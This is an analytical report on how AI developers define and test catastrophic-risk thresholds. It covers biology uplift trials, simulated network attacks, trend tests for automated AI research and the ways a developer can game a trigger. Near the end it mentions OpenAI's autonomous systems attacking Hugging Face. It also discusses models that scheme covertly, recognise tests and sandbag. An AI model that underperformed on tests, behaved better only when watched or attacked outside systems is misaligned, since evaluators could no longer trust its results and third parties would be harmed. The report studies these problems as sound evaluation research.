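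*Section 2*, a summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports that critical failures in that model's trial averaged 4.3. That is below the 4.5 that Anthropic had originally registered as a signal. But in February the company had changed the figure to 1.8, saying this better reflected the obstacles people meet when they take a protocol into a laboratory. The argument is reasonable if one critical failure is enough to ruin the work, but the change meant that a result the company would once have called important no longer counted as a signal.

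In a second trial in the Opus 4.6 card, twenty molecular biology PhDs had up to 20 hours to plan novel biological work. Those with the model scored about twice as high as those without. Anthropic had also required that some participants succeed completely, but the graders did not broadly judge any single plan highly creative or likely to work. The trial found no significant difference between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which is unsurprising with so few participants.

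### What happened in the laboratory

A written protocol leaves out the manual skill needed to follow it. Anthropic says it supported "an extensive wet-lab trial" to fill this gap, but it does not name the trial and says the results remain ambiguous.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial. Its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic uses to share tests with other developers. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All participants could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked without instruction on five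 tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

The AI group did make more progress. A larger share of it reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, against 55 percent of the internet group. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is compatible both with AI being no help and with AI doubling a novice's chances, so the result could not have established whether a trigger set at twofold uplift had been reached.

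The range is wide because so few people finished. The trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as took part, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in completion from 6.6 to 13.2 percent.

It is also unclear how much the trial's results depended on the models and how much on the participants. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image to the models, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Practised users or a better interface might have got more out of the same models.

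Novices gained much more from AI on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that AI access improved their results on nearly all the tasks, about fourfold on one test, and raised them above expert baselines on several. The two studies differ in more than their setting, but their results fit the account in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, which treats a biological attack as a chain of stages that must all succeed. If a novice had a 50 percent chance of planning correctly and a 2 percent chance of doing the practical work, perfect advice on planning would raise the overall chance from 1 percent to only 2 percent. Most quick tests measure planning. The same paper warns that laboratory automation and biological design tools are lowering the practical barriers, so the practical work may not remain such a strong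 limit.

By the time the trial's results appeared in February 2026, Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and no participant had used either. One of the researchers who ran the trial counted four frontier models launched while it was under way (METR, 2026). Four people had worked on the trial for over a year. They had to design and pilot the tasks, get ethics approval and recruit participants, then wait while novices learned, failed and tried again. Companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

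Money is less of an obstacle. The trial cost $1.9 million, which falls between METR's estimates of about $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. Adding another model to a trial is also fairly cheap once the participants are in place.

METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quick tests that companies run on each model in between. This would work only where a company can tighten its safeguards after release, which a developer that has already published a model's weights cannot do. METR also assumes that a few months of higher risk would be tolerable, which is easier to accept when the risk is that a model helps novices than when it is one of the worst scenarios behind the higher threshold.

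### Tasks that a model does alone

Some capabilities can be tested without human participants. An agent task tests whether a model can reach a goal using the software tools it is given. This suits cyberattacks because real attacks also take place on computers. The TLO test simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview in six.

TLO, which tests models on a simulated network, covers the whole attack. The UK's AI Security Institute has run it independently, and models still often fail it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* finds no equivalent test in biology. For TLO, the paper proposes that any complete success within 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model processes) should serve as a simple common trigger. Both models would have set it off. A simulated network is only a proxy for a real one, and success on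 it does not show how often real attacks would succeed.

Agent tasks also become less informative as models improve. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research ability, so the company asked 16 of its staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting software. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with the five who disagreed with the majority, decided that they had misread the threshold or had since become more pessimistic, and reported that none of the 16 believed the model could replace such a researcher in that time. METR reviewed the company's risk report and observed that Anthropic's judgment about automated research rested mainly on this survey. A survey is a weak replacement for a test, particularly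 when the employer asks dissenting employees for a second answer.

### Testing for a break in the trend

Another way to measure automated AI research is to check whether AI progress has sped up, rather than test what a model can do in the laboratory. This requires a measure that stays useful for years, but individual benchmarks saturate within months. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines benchmarks of different difficulty into a single score. Easy benchmarks distinguish between weaker models and hard ones between stronger models, and the overlap puts all the models on one scale. The index remains useful as long as some of its benchmarks are unsaturated, and Epoch can add new ones. METR's time horizon, which measures the length of software tasks a model can complete, was an alternative, but it was close to saturation by May 2026.

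*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses the index in a test with three steps:

1. Score each of a company's leading models on the index.
2. Work out a baseline rate of improvement from a fixed period in the past.
3. Compare the newest model with one at least three months older. If the company has been improving at five times the baseline rate or more, the trigger goes off.

The baseline has to stay fixed. If it moved forward each year, steady acceleration would raise it and the trigger might never go off.

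For Claude, the paper calculates a baseline of 16.4 points a year from Claude 3 Opus, which scored 122, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 138 about a year later. Mythos Preview scored 161 in April 2026, 134 days after Opus 4.5 scored 145. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, which is 2.66 times the baseline and well short of five times. These scores can't be compared with Epoch's own figures because they come from an internal version of the index, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview distinguishes from the public one.

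The factor of five comes from OpenAI's framework, which refers to a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the usual time, sustained for several months. Anthropic's policy refers to double the usual rate over a year. The two are similar, because three months at five times the normal pace and a year at twice the normal pace would each put a company twelve months ahead of trend. By this measure, Mythos Preview put Anthropic about seven months ahead. Another three months at the same pace would have put it more than twelve months ahead.

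Anthropic's threshold also requires that AI plausibly caused much of the acceleration. In July 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 had not crossed this threshold.

Even a company that progressed at four times the baseline rate for a year would not trigger the trend test. The test also gives its signal late, because it measures improvement made before the new model was available to speed up research.

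A trigger based on the index would also miss a sudden gain in one dangerous skill, because an index built to average out the quirks of individual benchmarks tends to smooth over such a jump. Mythos Preview stayed well below the trigger, yet it succeeded in six of ten attempts at TLO. Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, had succeeded in none.

The test can't identify the cause of an acceleration either, because more computing power or more researchers could produce the same jump as automated research. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* suggests checking for unusual growth in computing power, but argues that the cause may not matter, since faster progress leaves less time to deal with every other risk.

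### Incidents as evidence

Real incidents can give useful warning if they are disclosed before a catastrophe, and they avoid the question of whether a test resembles the real world. They have already led Anthropic to raise its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low". In its August 2026 risk report, the company attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

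Data on ordinary cybercrime is plentiful but too imprecise to reveal a moderate change. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* cites an estimate of about $500 billion in global damage a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Its illustrative figure for the harm that AI could add is $68 billion, an increase too small to detect within that range. Incident reports required under the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 could narrow the range over time.

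Biology has the opposite problem. Sophisticated modern attacks are so rare that researchers have almost nothing to count.

### Can cheap tests predict expensive ones?

The slowness of laboratory trials would matter much less if benchmark scores or earlier models reliably predicted their results, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Before the trial by Hong and colleagues, subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 percent, so they had overestimated both the novices and the help that AI would give them. In planning the trial, the researchers had assumed an even larger effect from AI. They had also expected growing cells to be hard because it normally takes hands-on teaching, but more than half of the internet group managed it.

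Extrapolating from one model to the next has not worked much better. Anyone who extended the trend from 1.32 to 1.82 to 1.97 would have expected Opus 4.6 to pass the signal. In February 2026 Anthropic thought it highly probable that near-future models could cross its threshold for automating an entry-level researcher. Five months later it described Opus 5 as "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers.

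Automated scores are more predictable. Index scores have followed a nearly straight line for years, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, and success on simulated cyberattacks has risen fairly regularly with model capability. Forecasts seem to fail mainly when they use what a model can do to predict what a person can do with it.

A trial with one model gives only one point on the curve linking benchmark scores to laboratory success. By testing models of several strengths in the same trial, or running a trial every six months, researchers could begin to see whether more novices succeed when they use higher-scoring models. Until then, they won't know how much risk a benchmark score of 50 or 60 percent implies.

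### What a usable indicator needs

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* applies three criteria from earlier work by Murray and colleagues. An indicator should be unsaturated, so that it can still distinguish one model from the next. People outside the company should have validated it, and it should measure something tied to the harm. Experience with laboratory trials adds a fourth criterion, that developers must be able to repeat the measurement before the next model replaces the one they tested.

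The simulated cyberattack comes closest to meeting all four criteria. In biology, the Virology Capabilities Test is quick and several companies use it, but it covers only some of the steps toward causing harm. Anthropic's expert trials cover more of those steps, but no outsider has replicated them. The laboratory trial measures something closer to actual harm than either of these, but it is far too slow to run on every model.

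A developer can combine quick tests with occasional trials, running the tests on every model and using the trials to work out what the scores mean. It is important to retire a test before it saturates, because a replacement takes time to build and the old results are needed for comparison. A company that waits until every model passes will have no usable measurement when its models are most capable.

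For biology, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* sketches a trigger based on how much AI raises the chance of success at the practical stages, where novices now fail. Experts would estimate the effect at each stage, and the trigger would account for their uncertainty. A high score on a knowledge test alone would not set it off. Nobody has yet collected these estimates.

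## Setting the threshold and the margin for error

A test produces a score, a success rate or a split verdict from a panel of experts, and someone has to decide which results call for a response. That decision depends as much on the size of the possible harm as on the quality of the test.

### The cut-off

Restricting a system costs c whether or not the system is dangerous. Leaving it unrestricted risks harm H with probability p, an expected loss of pH. Restriction is the better choice if pH is larger than c, or:

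p > c / H

In the two-period example, restriction costs 10 and prevents harm of 100, so the cut-off is a 10 percent chance of danger. H includes only harm that the restriction would prevent. If the response came too late to prevent 30 percent of the harm, H would fall to 70 and the cut-off would rise to about 14 percent.

A test result moves the estimated chance that a system is dangerous above or below the cut-off. Suppose 200 of 1,000 systems are dangerous, and a test catches 90 percent of the dangerous ones but also flags 10 percent of the harmless ones. Then 20 dangerous systems and 720 harmless ones pass. A system that passes therefore has a 2.7 percent chance of being dangerous, and the developer can reasonably release it.

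Now suppose the test catches only 60 percent of the dangerous systems. It raises no alarm for 80 of them and for the same 720 harmless ones, so a system that sets off no alarm has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. That equals the cut-off, so the lack of an alarm is no longer reassuring. The alarms are still almost as informative as before, since 60 percent of them are correct, compared with 69 percent for the better test. A developer who judged the test by its alarms might not notice how much worse it had become.

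Larger harms require better tests. If the harm were 1,000, the cut-off would be 1 percent, and a negative result from the better test would not justify a release. For it to do so at the same false-alarm rate, the test would have to detect more than 96 percent of dangerous systems.

### Choosing a score

Most tests give a score, so the developer also has to choose the score that sets off the alarm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that dangerous models average 60 on a test and harmless ones average 40. Scores in both groups follow a bell curve, with about two-thirds of models within 10 points of their group's average. Before the test, the chance that a model is dangerous is still 20 percent.

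| Threshold | Chance of danger at that score | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models restricted | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 10% | 92% | 27% | 5.6 |
| 50 | 20% | 84% | 16% | 6.1 |
| 68 | 90% | 21% | 0.3% | 16.2 |

The best threshold is 46, the score at which the chance that a model is dangerous equals the cut-off. If harmless and dangerous models were equally common, a model scoring 46 would be more than twice as likely to be harmless as dangerous. The developer should still restrict it, because a miss does so much more harm than a false alarm. If the harm from a miss were 1,000, the threshold would fall to 34, and almost three-quarters of harmless models would trigger the restriction.

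The gap between 46 and the typical dangerous score of 60 is a safety margin. Its size depends on how widely scores vary and how bad it would be to miss a dangerous model, and developers know neither well. A slow response requires an additional margin. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold margin in scale between the models it tested and the threshold. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company dropped the figure in October 2024 because the science of evaluations wasn't mature enough to determine how large the margin should be. Anthropic also admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the margin. It instead required an argument that a model was sufficiently far from the threshold.

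### Ruling danger out or showing it

That change made the standard of evidence more important. A developer can restrict a model whenever it cannot rule out that the model is dangerous, or only once it has shown that the model is dangerous.

Under the cut-off rule, the first standard is better for catastrophic risks. If "shown" means a 90 percent chance of danger, waiting for that much evidence makes sense only when the harm is at most about 1.1 times the loss from restriction. Even "more likely than not" is too strict once the harm is more than twice that loss. In the table, the 90 percent standard has an expected loss of 16.2, higher than the loss of 10 from restricting every model without testing.

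But nobody can rule out danger completely, so a developer who took "cannot rule out" literally would restrict everything. The commitment therefore has to specify what probability of danger triggers a restriction, and c / H is that probability.

The rule also implies that costlier responses need stronger evidence of danger. If the potential harm is 100, a safeguard that costs 1 and prevents it is worthwhile at a 1 percent chance of danger, while a halt that costs 50 needs a 50 percent chance. Developers can therefore adopt the safeguard on evidence too weak to justify a halt.

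OpenAI did something like this with a model called Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level in its framework. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training.

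Proof came within a month, when Astra found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and in the core of an operating system during expert-led testing, and built working exploits for them. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that OpenAI then classed it as Critical, making it the first model to receive that rating. ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026) says the company limited the released version to defensive uses and planned to open its more advanced functions in stages. If OpenAI had waited for proof before acting, its staff would have kept using a Critical model under the old controls.

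OpenAI had already used the precautionary standard at its lower level, "High". *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes that OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High for biology in 2025, though it said it did "not have definitive evidence" for the rating. By December 2025 it was planning as though each new model could reach High for cyberattacks, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). One reason was that its models' scores on a hacking exercise had risen from 27 to 76 percent in about three months.

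### What the companies' thresholds say

A threshold can refer to a model's abilities (capability-based), the harm that would follow from its use (outcome-based), or the probability and size of the harm remaining after safeguards (risk-based). The wording determines what a developer has to measure.

OpenAI defines its cyber thresholds by what a model can do. Version 2 of its framework, published in April 2025, set two levels, High and Critical, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still used them in November 2026. A model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this by automating complete attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise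 and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

Under version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, a model reaches the threshold if it gives enough help with "high impact cyber attacks" to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". To apply this threshold, the company has to estimate how many attackers would use the model, what they could do without generative AI, and how much damage they would cause. A model could therefore be rated High under OpenAI's framework without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold.

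None of the three companies has a fully risk-based numerical threshold. Anthropic comes closest in its recommendations to the industry. It says that once a model can help people with basic technical training make known biological weapons, the developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". This standard takes safeguards into account, but Anthropic doesn't define "significantly".

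| Developer | Cyberattacks | Biological and chemical weapons (lower threshold) | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | Removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices | A generation of progress in a fifth of the 2024 time, for several months |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Severe additional expected harm | Severe additional expected harm from "low to medium resourced actors" | Progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
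| Anthropic, version 3.4 | None | Significant help to people with "basic technical backgrounds" | Replacement of all its researchers, or a doubling of the rate of progress through automation |

A threshold based on added help also needs a fixed point of comparison. OpenAI compares the help a novice gets from a model with the help available from the tools of 2021. Anthropic's higher biology threshold uses as its baseline a world with only the best AI models of 2023. If developers instead compared each model with its predecessor, every model might add only a little help, and the models might never reach the threshold, however dangerous they became.

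Loose wording can instead cause false alarms. Until May 2026, Anthropic's higher biology threshold covered models that could "significantly help" attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, make weapons capable of far more damage than past catastrophes. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* recounts that Anthropic conceded in April that many existing models already met this wording if it was read literally, but thought a literal reading missed the risk it had in mind. The current threshold covers models that could stand in for the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. This wording is more precise but also harder to meet, so the revision removed a false alarm only if Anthropic was right that merely significant help is not dangerous enough to trigger the threshold.

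### How Anthropic redefined its threshold for AI research

Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research several times in 2026. Before then it had two thresholds, a lower one for a model that could "fully automate the work of an entry-level ..." and a higher one for a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Crossing the lower threshold would have required Anthropic to develop a case explaining how it had dealt with the risks from misaligned models.

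On 10 February, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the remaining threshold was Anthropic's earlier definition of the higher one, a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year. Anthropic also stopped promising to develop such a case, and instead recommended that all developers make a strong argument for safety at this point.

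In April, version 3.1 specified that the rate of progress in AI capabilities had to double, which is harder to achieve than doubling researchers' productivity. Version 3.4 narrowed the definition again in July. Progress now has to be both twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. The trend must also seem "likely" to lead to even greater acceleration, whereas in version 3.1 it was enough that it "could".

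Suppose that AI progress would have slowed to half its usual rate, but automated research kept it steady. Progress would then be twice as fast as it would have been without AI, yet the threshold would not be met. Anthropic intends the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, which steady progress does not indicate. This reasoning is coherent, but someone worried about how much of the research AI now does would want an earlier warning. Anthropic acknowledges that adding earlier thresholds with lighter requirements may be sensible.

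The definition does allow Anthropic to act before the acceleration is visible, because it covers a doubling the company expects as well as one it observes. Anthropic used this provision in November, when it said in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold on the basis of "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). In a safety report dated one day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest model did not itself meet the threshold.

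METR had already questioned an earlier verdict in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). With access to non-public data, it found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Anthropic had publicly said that the acceleration was less than twofold. METR calculated from the company's private figures that it was 1.97, as Zinner reports, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed. No measurement of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the verdict depended on who had the burden of proof.

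A threshold based on expectations leaves a margin for test scores that arrive late, but is harder to check. Anthropic withheld its forecasts for future models from the public, and the prospectus did not identify the models or give their expected dates.

### From capabilities to expected harm

To compare thresholds written in such different terms, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* converts them into expected harm per year. For each type of attack:

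added harm = release factor × extra attacks × chance of success × harm per success

The paper begins by dividing an estimated $500 billion of annual cybercrime damage among ten types of attack, from mass phishing to national-scale sabotage. For ransomware against large companies, it assumes 50,000 attempts a year, half of them successful, and $4 million in damage per success, for a total of $100 billion.

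The paper then estimates what AI adds. It assumes that publicly available models as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would lead to 10 percent more ransomware attempts, or 5,000 more. It assumes that 60 percent of these would succeed, because Mythos Preview completed six of ten attempts at TLO, the simulated attack on a corporate network. Multiplying 5,000 by 0.6 and $4 million gives $12 billion. The same calculation for the other nine types brings the total to $67.9 billion.

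The last step multiplies the total by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access. It is 2 for open weights, because users can copy the model, remove its safeguards and build it into automated tools. When only vetted customers have access, the factor ranges from 0.001 for unskilled attackers, who would rarely pass the checks, to 0.09 for states, which can pose as legitimate customers.

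| Release | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Open weights | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | Less than $0.01 billion |

The paper compares these totals with $1 billion, a figure taken from California's SB 53, which applies it to a single incident. To keep the totals below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of the public-access level. Applying the cut-off rule would instead mean comparing the harm a restriction prevents with what it costs. Adding safety filters would prevent about $29 billion of harm a year, and moving from filtered access to vetted customers would prevent another $39 billion. Each step is worthwhile if users and the developer would lose less than the harm it prevents. The paper doesn't estimate these losses,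 so its method can be used to rank ways of releasing a model but isn't enough to choose between them.

The paper acknowledges that its numbers are weak. Most of them, including all the release factors, are the authors' own assumptions. They chose the figures for the ten attack types to add up to $500 billion, an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of five in one direction and two in the other. They also ignored the help AI gives defenders, although 73 percent of the added harm comes from phishing, common malware and similar attacks, where they think defensive AI is most developed. If defenders cancelled three-quarters of the added harm from those attacks, the total added harm would fall to $30.7 billion.

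The chance of success is just as uncertain. Multiplying estimates for each stage of a network attack gives 8.4 percent, while the figure taken from TLO is 60 percent. The paper does not resolve this sevenfold difference.

It nevertheless concludes that the added harm from public access exceeds $1 billion across the whole range of damage estimates. That holds if only one of these assumptions changes, but not if they all do. If the success rate is 8.4 percent, defenders cancel all the phishing and other common attacks, and baseline damage is $100 billion, the added harm is about $0.55 billion.

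The total could be too low because the calculation applies the higher success rate only to extra attacks. If existing ransomware gangs also used the model and their success rate rose from 50 to 60 percent, they would cause another $20 billion of damage. Fully automated attacks could also become far more numerous than the paper assumes.

A more basic problem is that the total depends little on the test result. A model that never completed TLO would still add $49.9 billion, compared with $55.9 billion for one at GPT-5.5's level. Expected harm therefore can't justify making a first success on TLO the trigger, since weaker models would already be far above $1 billion. The paper justifies the trigger separately, by arguing that no model before 2026 had completed the attack and that the first success marked a real change in capability.

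### GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview

The releases of GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview in April 2026 show how much having a threshold can matter. OpenAI's High rating triggered safeguards for GPT-5.5, which had completed TLO in two of ten attempts.

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced about two weeks earlier, completed TLO in six. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, it also solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking exercises and found a flaw that let attackers run their own code on computers using the FreeBSD operating system. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* judges that Mythos Preview met OpenAI's definition of High, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold.

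Anthropic had once planned to set a threshold for cyber capabilities. Version 2.2 of its policy described the worrying capabilities but said that the threshold and the required safeguards were "not clear at present". Version 3.0 dropped the category six weeks before Mythos Preview appeared. Anthropic gave no reason in the policy, though Williams and Freund suggest that it may have come to think cyberattacks were unlikely to be catastrophic.

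The two models may have been closer in ability than their TLO results suggest. Both completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. If two equally capable models had eight full successes between them, the split would be at least this uneven about 17 percent of the time. The exact gap matters little for the proposed TLO trigger, though, because both models would have set it off.

Ten attempts can also be too few when the trigger is a single success. A model that succeeds one time in ten on average would fail all ten attempts about 35 percent of the time. To avoid the opposite error of triggering on one lucky success, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But with the type of interval it specifies, one success always meets that condition. Requiring the lower end to exceed 1 percent would work better, since a model would then need two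 successes in ten. The number of attempts and the computing budget also have to be fixed in advance, because models succeed more often when they can process more text.

Mythos Preview still had safeguards, even though there was no cyber threshold. Anthropic kept it under the safeguards required by the lower biology threshold: filters on dangerous requests, access controls and security for the model's weights. The biology filters would do little against hacking, but securing the weights helps prevent every kind of misuse. Anthropic has also used cyber-specific safeguards on later models. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes some models in security tests that summer as "intentionally running without cyber safeguards", which implies that the safeguards were normally on.

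In November 2026, Anthropic went further and delayed a new model by six weeks, partly because of the risk of hacking, although its policy still had no cyber threshold. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the filters against misuse "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company also limited employees' use of the model. Amodei said the delay could last longer if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress by January. A company can hold back a model without a threshold, but Anthropic had not specified in advance what result would require a delay or end it.

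## Protecting the trigger from gaming

A developer that has promised a burdensome response has a reason to hope its tests find nothing. Karnofsky described this incentive at Anthropic when the company rewrote its policy in February 2026. People there generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves once a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, for weapons or for automated research. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that much security in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or doing something equivalent.

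Declaring that a threshold had been crossed could therefore have badly damaged the company, with little visible benefit to the public. Karnofsky wrote that this put "distortive pressures" on risk assessment. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the dangerous capabilities and that the safeguards were on track, but he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

His account is valuable because he was close to these decisions. But he had also spent about a year pushing for the new policy, which dropped the commitment to pause, and the pressure was one of his arguments for it. Someone who liked the old policy could accept everything he says and conclude that people with less to lose should have made the decision.

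The pressure exists because a developer bears most of the loss from a restriction but only part of the harm from a missed danger. In the earlier example, a restriction causes a loss of 10, a dangerous model causes harm of 100, and the best threshold is a score of 46. If the developer expects to bear only a fifth of the harm, it will want to restrict a model only when the chance of danger exceeds 50 percent, which corresponds to a score of 57. That threshold catches 62 percent of dangerous models instead of 92 percent. The expected loss to society rises from 5.6 to 9.2, almost as much as the loss of 10 from restricting every model without testing. This can happen without anyone lying. Banks face a similar temptation when they calculate the capital ratios that regulators use as triggers.

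### How a developer could avoid the trigger

The simplest way to game the trigger is to test a model without trying very hard. Scores depend heavily on the setup, as one of Anthropic's coding tests showed, though that result is not evidence that anyone tested weakly on purpose. If testers get ten points less out of each model than a determined user would, a threshold of 46 catches only 66 percent of dangerous models. Outsiders could discover weak testing by getting much higher scores from the same model, but they would find it harder to show that it was deliberate, because a hurried test and a deliberately weak one look alike. Anthropic has made testing stronger in at least one way, by giving outside cyber evaluators models with reduced safeguards so that blocked requests don't hide what the models can do.

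A developer can also choose tests that are likely to reassure it, or read unclear results favourably. The best-documented case is the survey of 16 employees that Anthropic used in February 2026 to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic told employees in the survey that it was a main input on "ruling out or in" the next safety level. The most important question was in a table of capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". The lowest probability that employees could choose was "<50% chance", so if all 16 had put the chance at 40 percent, the survey would have recorded unanimous agreement that it was unlikely.

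One of the five dissenting employees whom Anthropic questioned again never directly answered, but the company still counted that employee among those who thought the model fell short of the threshold. METR had no reason to think that the company had pressed these employees hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but it based this on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research, rather than on the survey. A developer deciding whether to release a model doesn't yet have evidence from public use.

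*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with the private version that METR read. The public version said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public wording was defensible, but it hid how close the company was to its threshold.

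Third, a developer could train a model on material so similar to the test that the result no longer reflects how the model performs elsewhere. A gap between its results on familiar tests and new ones would be a sign of this. Training can also distort test results without bad intent, though the closest evidence concerns tests of behaviour rather than capability. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research on training models not to scheme, meaning not to work covertly against their developers. The training reduced covert behaviour but also made the models more aware of their situation, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from models recognising when they were being tested.

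If the trigger applies only when a model is released, a developer can avoid it by keeping the model for its own staff. This would show up as a long gap between the date employees get a model and the date the public does. METR now asks for the date employees get access, and Brinsa describes it as one of the most useful dates in METR's work on Anthropic. Since February, Anthropic's risk reports have had to cover internal models too, but Williams and Freund note that this applies only to models the company judges significantly riskier than its public ones.

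Internal use of a model can also cause harm. In 2026 OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), testing the final version of a model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. None of this shows that a developer has held a model back to avoid a trigger. Developers also delay releases for ordinary reasons, including unfinished safeguards.

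Redefining the threshold is the easiest way of gaming a trigger to spot, because companies publish their policies, and it is also the best documented. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its lower threshold for automated research and tightened the signal in its virology trial, and both changes made its triggers harder to set off. The company had an argument for each change, and some were good. But an outsider can't tell whether it would have looked as hard for flaws in a threshold that was easy to stay below.

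In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects developers to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. He would prefer them to honour thresholds even when a crossing seems harmless. One possible compromise is to apply a new definition of a threshold only to models that haven't yet entered testing. That would sometimes leave a bad threshold in force for a few months, but it would stop a company from changing the rule for a model whose results it had already seen.

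Companies sometimes declare that a model has crossed a threshold even when this is against their interests. OpenAI classed Astra as Critical, which limited what it could do with its most capable model. The evidence was clear, so the company had little room to interpret it favourably. The pressure to do so probably matters most when the results are ambiguous.

### Models that recognise a test

Developers have a reason to avoid the trigger, but a model can distort the test result too. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness" and its deliberate underperformance "sandbagging."

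A model that recognises a capability test, such as a hacking exercise, still gets a valid score if it performs at its full ability. Tests of how a model tends to behave are more vulnerable, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Most of the evidence on test awareness concerns behaviour, so it is less relevant to capability triggers than it first appears.

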